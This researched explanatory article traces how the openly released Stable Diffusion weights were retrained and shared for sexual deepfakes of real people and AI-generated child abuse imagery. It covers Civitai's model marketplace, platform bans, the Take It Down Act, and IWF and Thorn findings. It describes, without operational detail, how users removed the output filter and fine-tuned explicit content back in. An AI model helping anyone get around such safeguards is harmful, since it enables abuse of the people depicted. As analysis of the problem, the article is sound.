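# Misuse of the openly released Stable Diffusion weights for explicit and abusive imagery

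## How the weights were released and retrained for explicit images

Stable Diffusion is a computer model that generates pictures from written descriptions. A group of academic researchers and start-ups released it to the public in August 2022. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the best-known image generators of the time, ran on their owners' servers and under their rules, but anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it at home. Within days people were using it to make pornography, and within months volunteers were retraining it to make better explicit images. Some of the resulting images were lawful adult art. Others were non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people who had not agreed to them, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The developers could not recall the files, so later attempts at control focused heavily on websites and the law.

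### What the weights are and who released them

The download consists mainly of *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them, using enormous quantities of captioned pictures, until the network becomes good at removing noise from an image. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text. This requires neither the training images nor a connection to the developers, so anyone with the weights can use the model's full abilities independently. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the announcement of 22 August 2022, gives the download size as a few gigabytes and the graphics memory required as 6.9 gigabytes, which a good home computer can handle.

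Four organisations contributed to Stable Diffusion, and their roles are easy to confuse. The most careful public reconstruction is the English High Court's 2025 judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, a copyright and trade mark suit brought by the photo agency. The design came from CompVis, a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, where Robin Rombach worked with Patrick Esser of the start-up Runway. LAION, a German non-profit, supplied LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion web image links with captions. Some of the links were later found to lead to abuse images. Stability AI, a company registered in England, provided the computing power and publicised the launch.

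At first only researchers could access the weights. Then, on or around 22 August, CompVis put versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its own pages at GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Getty argued that Stability AI was the real publisher. The judge disagreed. Stability AI had collaborated on the model and linked to the CompVis pages, but it had not published the weights there, and it bore no direct liability for Getty's claims about those downloads. It was responsible for the copies it ran on its own service, DreamStudio. The ruling does not clear Stability AI of all liability. It concerns intellectual property, Getty had expressly disavowed any claim of joint liability, and Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, lists an appeal as pending.

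Runway posted version 1.5, which CSAM investigators later encountered repeatedly, on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI asked for its removal, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c flagged the page and invited both companies to explain themselves publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that the model continued Esser and Rombach's work, denied any breach, and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request. Commenters in the thread guessed that Stability AI had been holding back 1.5 until it could make sexual deepfakes harder to produce. The page stayed up until 2024. One commitment in *Stable Safety*, a later Stability AI policy page, covers only versions that the company "developed exclusively", a description that does not fit 1.5.

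### The filter and the licence

The August release came with two safeguards. One was an output filter, a separate program that checks each finished picture and withholds those it classes as unsuitable. Stability AI said its purpose was to remove images the user might not want, so it was meant more to serve the user than to protect the person depicted. The operator of a hosted service controls such a filter, but people who run the model on a home computer can remove it, because the weights work without it. Within days of the release, Andy Baio (2022) pointed out in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* that the filter was on by default but not mandatory.

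The other safeguard was a licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M. It allows private and commercial use under conditions that anyone who redistributes the model must also pass on. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to the US Congress, summarises these conditions as a ban on "unlawful, exploitative, or misleading use". The model card for version 1.4 (the descriptive sheet that accompanies the weights), in a copy on Hugging Face, adds a list of misuses. Two of them bear on sexual images: impersonating people without their consent, and sexual content without the consent of "the people who might see it". Because the second item protects viewers, a person depicted in a fake nude has to rely on the first.

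A licence can also be enforced only after a breach. Somebody with legal standing has to learn of the breach, find the person responsible and take action, and a user working offline leaves no record on anyone else's server. The copyright grant is "irrevocable", as a commenter in the Hugging Face thread noted when defending Runway. A user who breaks the conditions may lose the legal right to the model but still has the file. The terms seem to have been stricter before the public release. The text that Esser replaced in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* had forbidden recipients to distribute the weights without the authors' consent.

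The people involved foresaw some of this. On 8 August 2022 Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, warned in a group chat later used as evidence before the High Court that someone could take the open model without its safeguards and "generate horrible things" under the name Stable Diffusion. The worry was largely about the brand, and the proposed remedy was to rename the academic model. CompVis advised against building products on the weights without further safety measures. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, defended openness on principle. In an interview that Baio quotes, he called OpenAI's restrictions "paternalistic" and argued that the benefits would far outweigh the harm and that such models were coming in any case.

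### Fine-tuning and LoRA

The original model could make explicit images, but people who wanted them complained that it made them badly, especially the anatomy. They turned to fine-tuning, which means training a general *base model*, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, further on a smaller, chosen set of images. The result is called a *fine-tune*. The base model has already learned faces, fabric and light from a vast number of pictures, so the new images only need to cover what is missing. People who could never pay to train a model from scratch can often afford to fine-tune one. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Mostaque compared the model to a pizza base to which the community adds its own toppings, and said that putting content into a model is much easier than taking it out.

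Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight and produce another file as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which researchers first devised for language models, is cheaper. It freezes the base model and trains a small addition. Take one of the model's tables of numbers, a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and computes with

W + BA

in its place, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Training adjusts only B and A. Suppose, with invented dimensions, that W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and so a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, together they hold 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the original. The shared dimension, 8, is the rank. It limits how complicated the correction can be, but a narrow subject, such as one drawing style or one person's face, may need only a simple correction.

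A LoRA is a small file that works only when a user loads it alongside the base model. Any number of LoRAs can use the same base, and each is easy to copy and send. A website can delete its own copy of a LoRA or the base model, but it cannot delete the copies on private disks. By mid-October 2022, people had downloaded the open version of Stable Diffusion more than 200,000 times, according to Stability AI. The small size and easy copying of LoRAs also make it practical to produce a *deepfake model*, a fine-tune or LoRA that reproduces one identifiable person, and to share it on sites such as Civitai.

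### Unstable Diffusion and the dispute over version 2.0

Two days after the public release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to explicit Stable Diffusion images. Baio reproduces the ban notice from one of them, which cites the site's rule against non-consensual intimate media. He presumes that a rush of fake celebrity nudes prompted the bans. Unstable Diffusion, which became the best-known group making explicit images with the model, started on Reddit the same month and grew on Discord, a chat platform. Its members began by sharing pictures and later improved the model. A model learns what words mean from the captions on its training images, so better explicit images required better captions, and volunteers in the group labelled the images.

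Stability AI, meanwhile, released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022, this time under its own name and with weights trained from scratch. The model cards for the 1.x versions had acknowledged that LAION-5B contained adult material. For 2.0, the company ran LAION's detector of sexual content over the training data, at a setting the model card calls "conservative", and removed the images it flagged.

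Mostaque defended the filter as a way to prevent sexual images of children. He told users on Discord, "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual content), according to The Decoder. Stability AI promotes its model with a picture of an astronaut riding a pink horse, which the model can draw because it has learned about astronauts, horses and pink separately. A model that has learned what children and sexual images look like can combine those too, even if no training picture did. The operator of a closed service can refuse such requests, but a developer who gives the weights away never sees them and has to address the problem in the training data. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, reported the same reasoning and said it did not stop the accusations of censorship.

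The users had a serious argument against a company removing nude and erotic art for everyone because of what some people might do. Such art, when made by adults and depicting adults or nobody in particular, is lawful in many countries and has a long history. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion told The Decoder that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. The comparison is weak because the model, unlike a brush, supplies the skill. In the October thread about version 1.5, a commenter had already argued that abusers were a minority, and that governments should prosecute illegal uses instead of letting companies cripple the tool. The complaint about breadth is fair, since the filter did not distinguish artistic nudes from the images Mostaque was worried about.

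Mostaque's position also had a flaw. One reply to critics was that they could fine-tune sexual content back in, but anyone who does that to 2.0 ends up with a model trained on both images of children and sexual content, the combination the filter was meant to prevent. The filter did make the unmodified model much less capable of producing such images, so misuse took extra work or an older version.

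Unstable Diffusion proposed the other option Mostaque had described, keeping explicit images in the training data and leaving out children. On 9 December it opened a Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign to pay for its own models, complaining that the last company to release open image models had put out a "heavily neutered" successor. Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project* quotes the group's ethics guidelines, which promised to exclude all children from the training data to prevent abuse through its own hosted service. This would have met Mostaque's objection to the model as released, but it would not have protected adults from being depicted in fake pornography. The group also planned to release its models openly, so others could have trained them further on images of children.

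Artists had further objections. According to Game World Observer, the plan called for 75 million training images, about 25 million of them from ArtStation, DeviantArt and Behance, where illustrators post their portfolios. Critics called this theft and raised the prospect of non-consensual pornography. Kickstarter suspended the campaign on 21 December. By then, *Kickstarter Boots AI-Generated Art Projects* reports, 867 backers had pledged $56,177 against a goal of $25,000. Backers had not been charged, although Kotaku wrote of refunds. According to a notice to one backer, which darjr copied to a games forum in *Kickstarter Bans AI Art project*, Kickstarter had cancelled the pledge and would take no money.

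Kickstarter's suspension notice gave only the site's general grounds for suspensions. *Our Current Thinking on the Use of AI-Generated Image Software*, which Kickstarter published at the same time, comes closest to an explanation. It lists two considerations, whether a project draws on artists' work without their knowledge or consent and whether it exploits a community or puts anyone at risk of harm. Unstable Diffusion blamed "a loud subset of artists" and asked supporters to give through its own website. It later ran a paid image service.

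### Why many users stayed with version 1.5

Users also objected to changes in 2.0 that had nothing to do with sexual content. The new version used a different text encoder, the component that converts a user's words into a form the image model can use, and many prompts no longer produced the results users were used to. Names of living artists and celebrities had much less effect. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* attributed this to the deliberate removal of names from the captions. Mostaque denied having filtered out artists and attributed the change to the encoder, whose training data included fewer of them. On the Stable Diffusion forum, 2.0 was called "a step back", and some comments were harsher.

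Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that its filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people along with the pornography, which made people harder to generate well. Version 2.1, released two weeks after 2.0, used a looser setting that still removed adult content.

By then users had version 1.5 on their own disks. It could still make nudes and recognisable celebrities, and the prompt phrasing people had already learned still worked on it. Fine-tuning gave them another reason to stay with 1.5. A LoRA adjusts one particular set of weights, and Stability AI had trained 2.0 from scratch, so add-ons made for 1.5 did not fit it. Each new add-on for 1.5 therefore gave users a little more to lose by switching. A month before 2.0 appeared, the commenter who had defended artistic nudes in the Hugging Face thread predicted that fewer people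 would upgrade if the new versions were restricted.

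## Sexual images of real adults and the sites that share models

Someone who trains a LoRA of a film star at home can upload it to a model-sharing site, where thousands of strangers can use it to make pictures of that film star without collecting photographs or learning how training works. The best-known such site for image models is Civitai, based in Boise, Idaho, which opened a few months after Stable Diffusion's release. By August 2023 it held tens of thousands of models and drew an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023).

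### How one person's model reaches thousands

An uploader gives the model a page with a name, a description, searchable tags and example pictures. Other users find it by searching or browsing, then rate it, comment on it and download it. Popular creators gain status, and for a time Civitai ranked the makers of celebrity models on a leaderboard. Users can also tip creators in Buzz, a virtual currency they buy with real money.

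Civitai also runs models on rented servers for people who lack a suitable computer. This lets more people use the models, but it also lets Civitai read each request and refuse it. The technology news site 404 Media found that users were trying to make sexual images of real people this way. Civitai responded by limiting sexual images of named celebrities on its generator.

In late 2023 the site added *bounties*, or paid requests. A user describes what they want, supplies sample pictures and offers Buzz, and others compete to fulfil the request. This lets someone with no technical skill commission a model of a chosen person. Soon after the launch, 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that at least one bounty was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

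### Counting the deepfake models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". These models were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024, and four in five were LoRAs. From an initial check, the researchers concluded that nearly all of them aimed to produce photorealistic images of identifiable people. Some of these people were not very famous. More than 1,000 models carried Instagram tags, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

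One account had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one. Tips totaled roughly $1,500, so they can hardly explain why so many models were uploaded.

The often-quoted figure that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a second, smaller dataset. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models whose names mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, dropped the rarely used ones, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. Flux is a newer open model from Black Forest Labs, which Robin Rombach and other creators of Stable Diffusion founded. It came out in August 2024, only months before the data ended.

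| Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled models | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Deepfake models | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| of these, on Civitai | 799 | 1,085 |
| of these, on Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |
| Share of deepfake models depicting women | 95% | 97% |
| Downloads of deepfake models from Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux caught up with Stable Diffusion in deepfake downloads within about four months of its release in August 2024, and that December about 44% of Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. Stable Diffusion was still a significant part of the problem, however. The search found only models that mentioned the base model in their names, and many do not. Most of the celebrity models uploaded before Flux's release were presumably for Stable Diffusion or one of its descendants.

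Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, studied only Civitai but covered far more of it, using the records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models posted over about two years. They found that 33,804 of the add-on models, or 15%, carried a "person of interest" flag marking a real person's likeness. This is close to the count of celebrity tags, as one would expect from two labels on the same site at about the same time, and adding the two figures would count most of the models twice.

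The researchers had three language models identify the people from file names and tags, kept only answers on which the models sufficiently agreed, and merged duplicates, which left 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group among both men and women, and adult performers were the second largest among women. The method can recognise only people with a public record, so it largely misses private individuals.

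Wagner and Cetinic also found that the share of images rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The ten most downloaded full models mostly produced nudes when the researchers asked only for a woman, but frequently produced someone in work clothes when they asked for a man. The unmodified Stable Diffusion models showed a similar but weaker bias. Version 1.5 was still the main version in use, and at least 20 of the 30 most downloaded add-ons were made for it.

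Part of the bias may come from captions. Few people caption their training pictures by hand. Most use automatic tools that draw on the vocabulary of an anime picture board, which has many sexual terms but few of most other kinds. Among the models of real people that Wagner and Cetinic could check, 42.6% had captions containing terms from this vocabulary, sexual or otherwise.

### What people paid for

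In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied what users requested on Civitai rather than what creators uploaded. They collected 4,847 public bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and sorted them using Civitai's own image ratings, a language model and some checking by a human annotator. Requesters had picked a winner in 84% of cases. Most bounties asked for LoRAs, which can keep circulating after the requester has paid.

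About 48% of the bounties were explicit, and from September 2024 explicit requests made up more than half of the weekly total. Ghosh and colleagues counted a bounty as explicit if any sample image was rated R or above, and Civitai's R rating covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity. Only 17% of bounties included an image with the most extreme rating. Wagner and Cetinic, at least in their analysis by gender, counted everything above the mildest rating, including images of revealing clothes, so their 80% is not directly comparable with this 48%.

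Deepfake requests made up just under 7% of the market (323 bounties). Of these, 290 sought women and 32 sought men. Only 24 were openly explicit, but buyers may have meant to make explicit images with others, since a LoRA ordered with clothed sample pictures may also work for nudes. The count is probably also low because the language model refused to process the most explicit images, so among explicit bounties the researchers could search only titles and descriptions for signs of a real person.

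Civitai was supposed to display a notice on bounties requesting a real person's likeness. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit deepfake bounties but only 58.3% of the explicit ones, where it mattered most. The second percentage is based on just 24 bounties, about ten of which lacked the notice, so a few different decisions would have changed it a lot. The gap is evidence of careless enforcement, but only a rough measure of it.

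The notice could not establish consent. In three bounties the requester claimed to be the person depicted. In a fourth, other users challenged the requester, who replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai had no way to check this, and the woman could not object unless she happened to find the page.

None of the three studies measures how many sexual images people made. One download may lead to no pictures or to ten thousand, one person may download a model several times, and files pass through private groups that no researcher has counted. Hawkins and colleagues decided on ethical grounds not to run the deepfake models. They looked for sexual intent in tags and descriptions, where uploaders had good reason to hide it. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the celebrity models, but the tag "nsfw" appeared on only 46 models. Some likeness models have innocent uses, such as political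 satire. Somebody made a model of each of the 8,243 people named, but nobody knows how many of them appear in fake pornography or have suffered from it.

### From a partial ban to a full one

Civitai's early rules forbade showing real people "in any mature or suggestive context". The rules covered what visitors could see on the site, such as example pictures, but not what a model could produce after download. An uploader who illustrated a model of an actress with clothed portraits was therefore within the rules, which Hawkins and colleagues call a loophole. People could ask Civitai to remove their likeness, but first they had to discover that the model existed.

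In August 2024 Civitai prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, though Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. It made larger changes in spring 2025, under pressure from a payment company it did not name. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the site banned several kinds of fetish content, stopped creators from earning money on real people's likenesses, and made that material harder to find.

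The payment company cut Civitai off despite these concessions, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The day before, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, famous or private, clothed or not. Its *Policy Update* (2025) describes the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

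Tensor.Art, a rival site that also hosts models and generates images, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models too, and likewise blamed payment companies. 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that the site called the restriction temporary. It is unclear whether Tensor.Art has since lifted it.

Payment companies thus achieved within weeks what two years of press coverage had not. Their pressure is imprecise, however. It also removed fictional depictions of hypnosis, which harm no identifiable person, and the full ban covered models of politicians as well as actresses. Payment companies also do not answer to any court or electorate for what they prohibit.

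### What the bans achieved

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their models before deletion, and users organised to save them. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The reporter traced these models using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who had found at least 50,000 deletions. The users gave the files bland names, so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find the model of her.

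By those figures, about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on the one site the reporter checked. The true share is higher, since the archivists were still at work and other copies sit on private disks. Even so, casual users who could once search for a name and press a button now had to know where to look. The bans seem to have hindered them more than people determined enough to keep an archive. No count exists of the images themselves before and after the bans.

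Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media's questions, and its rules were open to dispute. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented, and concluded that all the deepfake models they found on the site probably broke it. A few months later, 404 Media read the policy as forbidding non-consensual sexual content but not likeness models as such. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later described dozens of models on the site whose names advertised pornographic images of female celebrities, and these models break the policy on either reading.

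Hugging Face hosts Spaces, small applications that let visitors run a model in the browser. For its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces, and seven of them undressed a woman in a photograph on a plain request. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, it found signs that 3% checked their output and that none checked users' requests. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces to see what visitors wanted. Some 73% of requests were sexual, and 83% of those, or about three in five of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Visitors to a few test Spaces may not be typical of Hugging Face's users, and the figures concern current image editors, not Stable Diffusion specifically.

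The report drew official attention within days. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, cited it in a letter to Hugging Face's chief executive that is posted on the committee's website (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face's enforcement of its content policy had become more pressing with the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of the company.

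Civitai has meanwhile split its business. In October 2025 it turned a tamer version of the site into a separate platform that takes credit cards. In April 2026, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, it made the main address safe for work and moved all mature content to a second site. Sogni, a competitor, adds in *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026) that the second site accepts only cryptocurrency. If so, card companies no longer have leverage over the part of the business they objected to. Civitai's rules still ban depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues report that both explicit and non-explicit deepfake bounties were still on the site when they wrote.

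Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025, and Civitai removed the company's core models from its on-site generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025).

### What the Take It Down Act covers

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, took effect in the week of Civitai's ban. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It expressly includes "digital forgeries", meaning images made or altered by computer that a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it.

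Since 19 May 2026, websites that host users' content have had a separate duty to offer a way to report such images, remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

Both parts of the Act concern pictures. A LoRA is a file of numbers that depicts nobody until someone runs it, so on an ordinary reading the woman it imitates can demand that the site remove a nude example image from the model's page, but not the model itself. The Act also does not punish a person who makes a fake nude and shows it to no one. A prosecutor might argue that someone who supplied a deepfake model had helped with a later publication, but would have to connect the supplier to that particular crime. Civitai's own ban went much further than the Act required, since it also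 covered models and pictures of fully clothed people.

European lawmakers plan to target the tools more directly by banning apps that undress people. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, argues that this ban would also miss its target, because the models that do this need not be apps and are available from Hugging Face.

### Are open weights the cause?

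Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the strongest reason to doubt it. In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok on a large scale to undress women in photographs. The image generator ran on xAI's servers, the public did not have its weights, and nobody needed to train a LoRA. xAI promised to stop the abuse, but in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on the platform.

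"Nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs that users upload, also reach many people. YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue summarized in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). It is harder to say which side of the argument this supports, because an app's customers see only a website, but its operator may well be running an open model behind it, as Hugging Face's Spaces do.

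So open weights are not necessary for mass-producing fake nudes, and a hosted service with weak rules can reach more people faster than a file that users must install. But the operator of a hosted service can tighten its rules later. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse the kind of request that most of the tested Spaces carried out, according to Stan, and xAI could have made Grok do the same at any time. Civitai did tighten its rules, but deleting models from its site did not affect the copies users had already downloaded.

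## Child abuse imagery: what investigators found

UK law goes much further than the Take It Down Act by making it a crime to possess a sexual image of a child, even if software made the image and the child does not exist. Researchers therefore cannot simply collect and count such images, as they did with the models on Civitai. Most of the public evidence comes from child-protection organisations, especially the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity with legal permission to view, assess and keep abuse images.

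### How the IWF finds and classifies images

Technology companies, governments and the public fund the IWF. Its hotline takes reports from the public, and its analysts also search for material. When they judge an image criminal under UK law, they seek its removal and convert it into a hash, a code that helps others recognise copies. According to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), analysts can search the ordinary web and the dark web, which people reach with special software that hides their identity. They do not enter encrypted chats or peer-to-peer networks, or go behind most paywalls, and they cannot see images that stay on someone's own computer.

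Analysts sort AI images under two sets of laws. The Protection of Children Act 1978 and section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 cover indecent photographs of children and *pseudo-photographs*, which are images that appear to be photographs. A prosecutor does not have to prove whether the image came from a camera or a computer. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers *prohibited images*, such as drawings and cartoons, that do not look photographic. The offence under the 2009 Act has more conditions and carries a shorter maximum sentence.

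The dividing line is a matter of judgement, and IWF analysts found it harder to apply to AI images than to ordinary CSAM. The line also means that as image generators improve, more of their criminal output falls under the more serious offence.

### Two months on one forum

For its 2023 report, the IWF identified every AI-generated image posted to one dark web forum that September. It returned to the same forum in spring 2024 and published the results in *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024).

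| IWF counts from one forum | September 2023 | 9 March to 7 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted, including duplicates | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 | 12,148 |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Criminal share of images assessed | 27% | 29% |
| Criminal share of images posted | 15% | 25% |

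Criminal images rose from about 15% of everything posted in 2023 to 25% six months later, in 2024. This comparison is rough because the 2024 analysts removed duplicates before counting criminal images, so 25% is probably a little low, and the number of duplicates in the 2023 figures is unknown. The criminal shares of assessed images, 27% in 2023 and 29% in 2024, are less comparable because the analysts chose which images to assess differently. In 2023 they assessed only the images that seemed most likely to be criminal, after setting aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly lawful. In 2024 they assessed every distinct image.

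A few prolific users posted much of the material in each month, and they were not all the same people both times. One of them arriving or leaving could have changed the totals considerably. The forum's users also preferred images of girls and relatively mild material, so neither month can be taken to represent the dark web as a whole.

The content changed in ways consistent with improving technology. The share of assessed images that looked realistic rose from about 82% in 2023 to 90% in 2024. Among the criminal pseudo-photographs, the share in Category A, the most severe of the three categories that UK courts use, rose from 22% to 32%. The IWF suggests that offenders had become better at producing complicated scenes, which image generators had previously handled badly. In 2023 the mix of severity was close to what the IWF found across the internet generally, contrary to a common belief that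 AI material was especially extreme.

Most of the images in both months were lawful, but in 2024 the analysts classed 2,980 of the lawful images of children as sexually exploitative.

### The totals since then

Outside that forum, AI material was rare at first. In 2023, 220 of the 392,660 reports the IWF handled (0.06%) contained AI-generated content, lawful or not. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI among more than 36 million (about 0.01%), though it collects reports differently.

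IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 8,029 realistic criminal images and videos for 2025, plus 82 prohibited images. Of the 8,029, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), 65% of the AI-generated videos were in Category A, the most severe category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

The IWF cautions that the number of videos it finds depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It adds that many open video models came out in 2025. Its analysts had the impression that people were switching from still images to video, although the IWF does not record this.

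The published totals support that impression. The IWF counted 15,036 items across 2024 and 2025. Subtracting the 2025 total leaves roughly 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of still images therefore seems to have fallen by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos multiplied.

In October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images of child sexual abuse in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) puts the numbers at 6,310 and 4,512, though subtracting the videos from the IWF's 2025 total gives 4,586 for that year. The new count covers still images only, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Guardian. The increase is real, but 2025 was a low year for still images, and the IWF found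 slightly fewer in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will far exceed those of 2024 and 2025.

In 2026 the IWF still described AI-generated material as a relatively small share of the illegal content it acts on.

### Which models offenders use

The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a US non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, published the first major study of the problem in June 2023. In *Generative ML and CSAM*, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) warned that sexual content indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common, and that people were using the same open models to make CSAM. Thorn had sampled online communities devoted to child sexual abuse and found that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files shared there, but that share had been rising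 since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was publicly released.

Thorn's November 2024 case study, *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, identifies Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that Runway released, as the most popular base model among offenders. It says the June 2023 research had already found that they used it widely. Offenders mostly used versions of 1.5 that other people had retrained for adult pornography, so the volunteers who improved the model's explicit images also gave offenders better models, whatever their intentions.

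Thorn considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 unusually dangerous partly because its training data included explicit images of adults as well as ordinary images of children. Emad Mostaque gave the same reason for filtering version 2.0. The training data for 1.5 also included some child sexual abuse material.

Thorn also updated its earlier sample. Photorealistic AI images still made up about 1% of the abuse files, but the share of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66% to 82.8%.

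Thorn's finding about Stable Diffusion 1.5 is credible because its staff study these communities directly, but Thorn does not say how many images or offenders the finding is based on. The 2023 and 2024 reports are also not independent of each other. Thorn contributed to both, and Rebecca Portnoff, who leads its data science, co-wrote the first. As corroboration, Thorn cites *The dark reality of Stable Diffusion* (Downing, 2024), an article from the image-forensics firm CameraForensics that describes offenders exploiting "Stable Diffusion and related tools".

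In its public reports, the IWF does not say the same about 1.5. It removed the names of offenders' tools from its 2023 report to avoid helping anyone. The report says that offenders overwhelmingly favoured one open model and preferred its earlier versions, because the developers had removed pornography from the training data of later ones. Elsewhere, it describes this same change in Stable Diffusion 2.0, so the favoured model was almost certainly Stable Diffusion, in versions before 2.0. Those could include 1.5, the versions that CompVis published, or both.

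By spring 2024, the IWF saw some offenders moving to newer models. Users of the forum linked directly to models apparently trained on CSAM. Of these, 35% were for a newer base model, which the IWF again did not name, and the rest were for older ones. This is compatible with Thorn's claim a few months later that 1.5 was still the most popular.

The IWF also examined the metadata in the 12,148 image files from the forum. Only 1,290 files contained a record of which full model had produced the picture. In at least 70% of those, it was a model that anybody could download from a public site, and the rest may have come from models trained on CSAM. Offenders routinely strip metadata from their files, so the sample may reflect the habits of a few careless people. Still, the findings suggest that much of the material came from openly available models.

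The 2026 report is less specific, mentioning Stable Diffusion only as one example of a popular image generator. The IWF says that open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders because no operator can refuse a request or keep a record of it, a reason that would apply to any model with open weights. Offenders distrust cloud services because an operator could trace them. But less cautious people do use online services, and the IWF has found criminal images on chatbot sites and websites that generate pornography.

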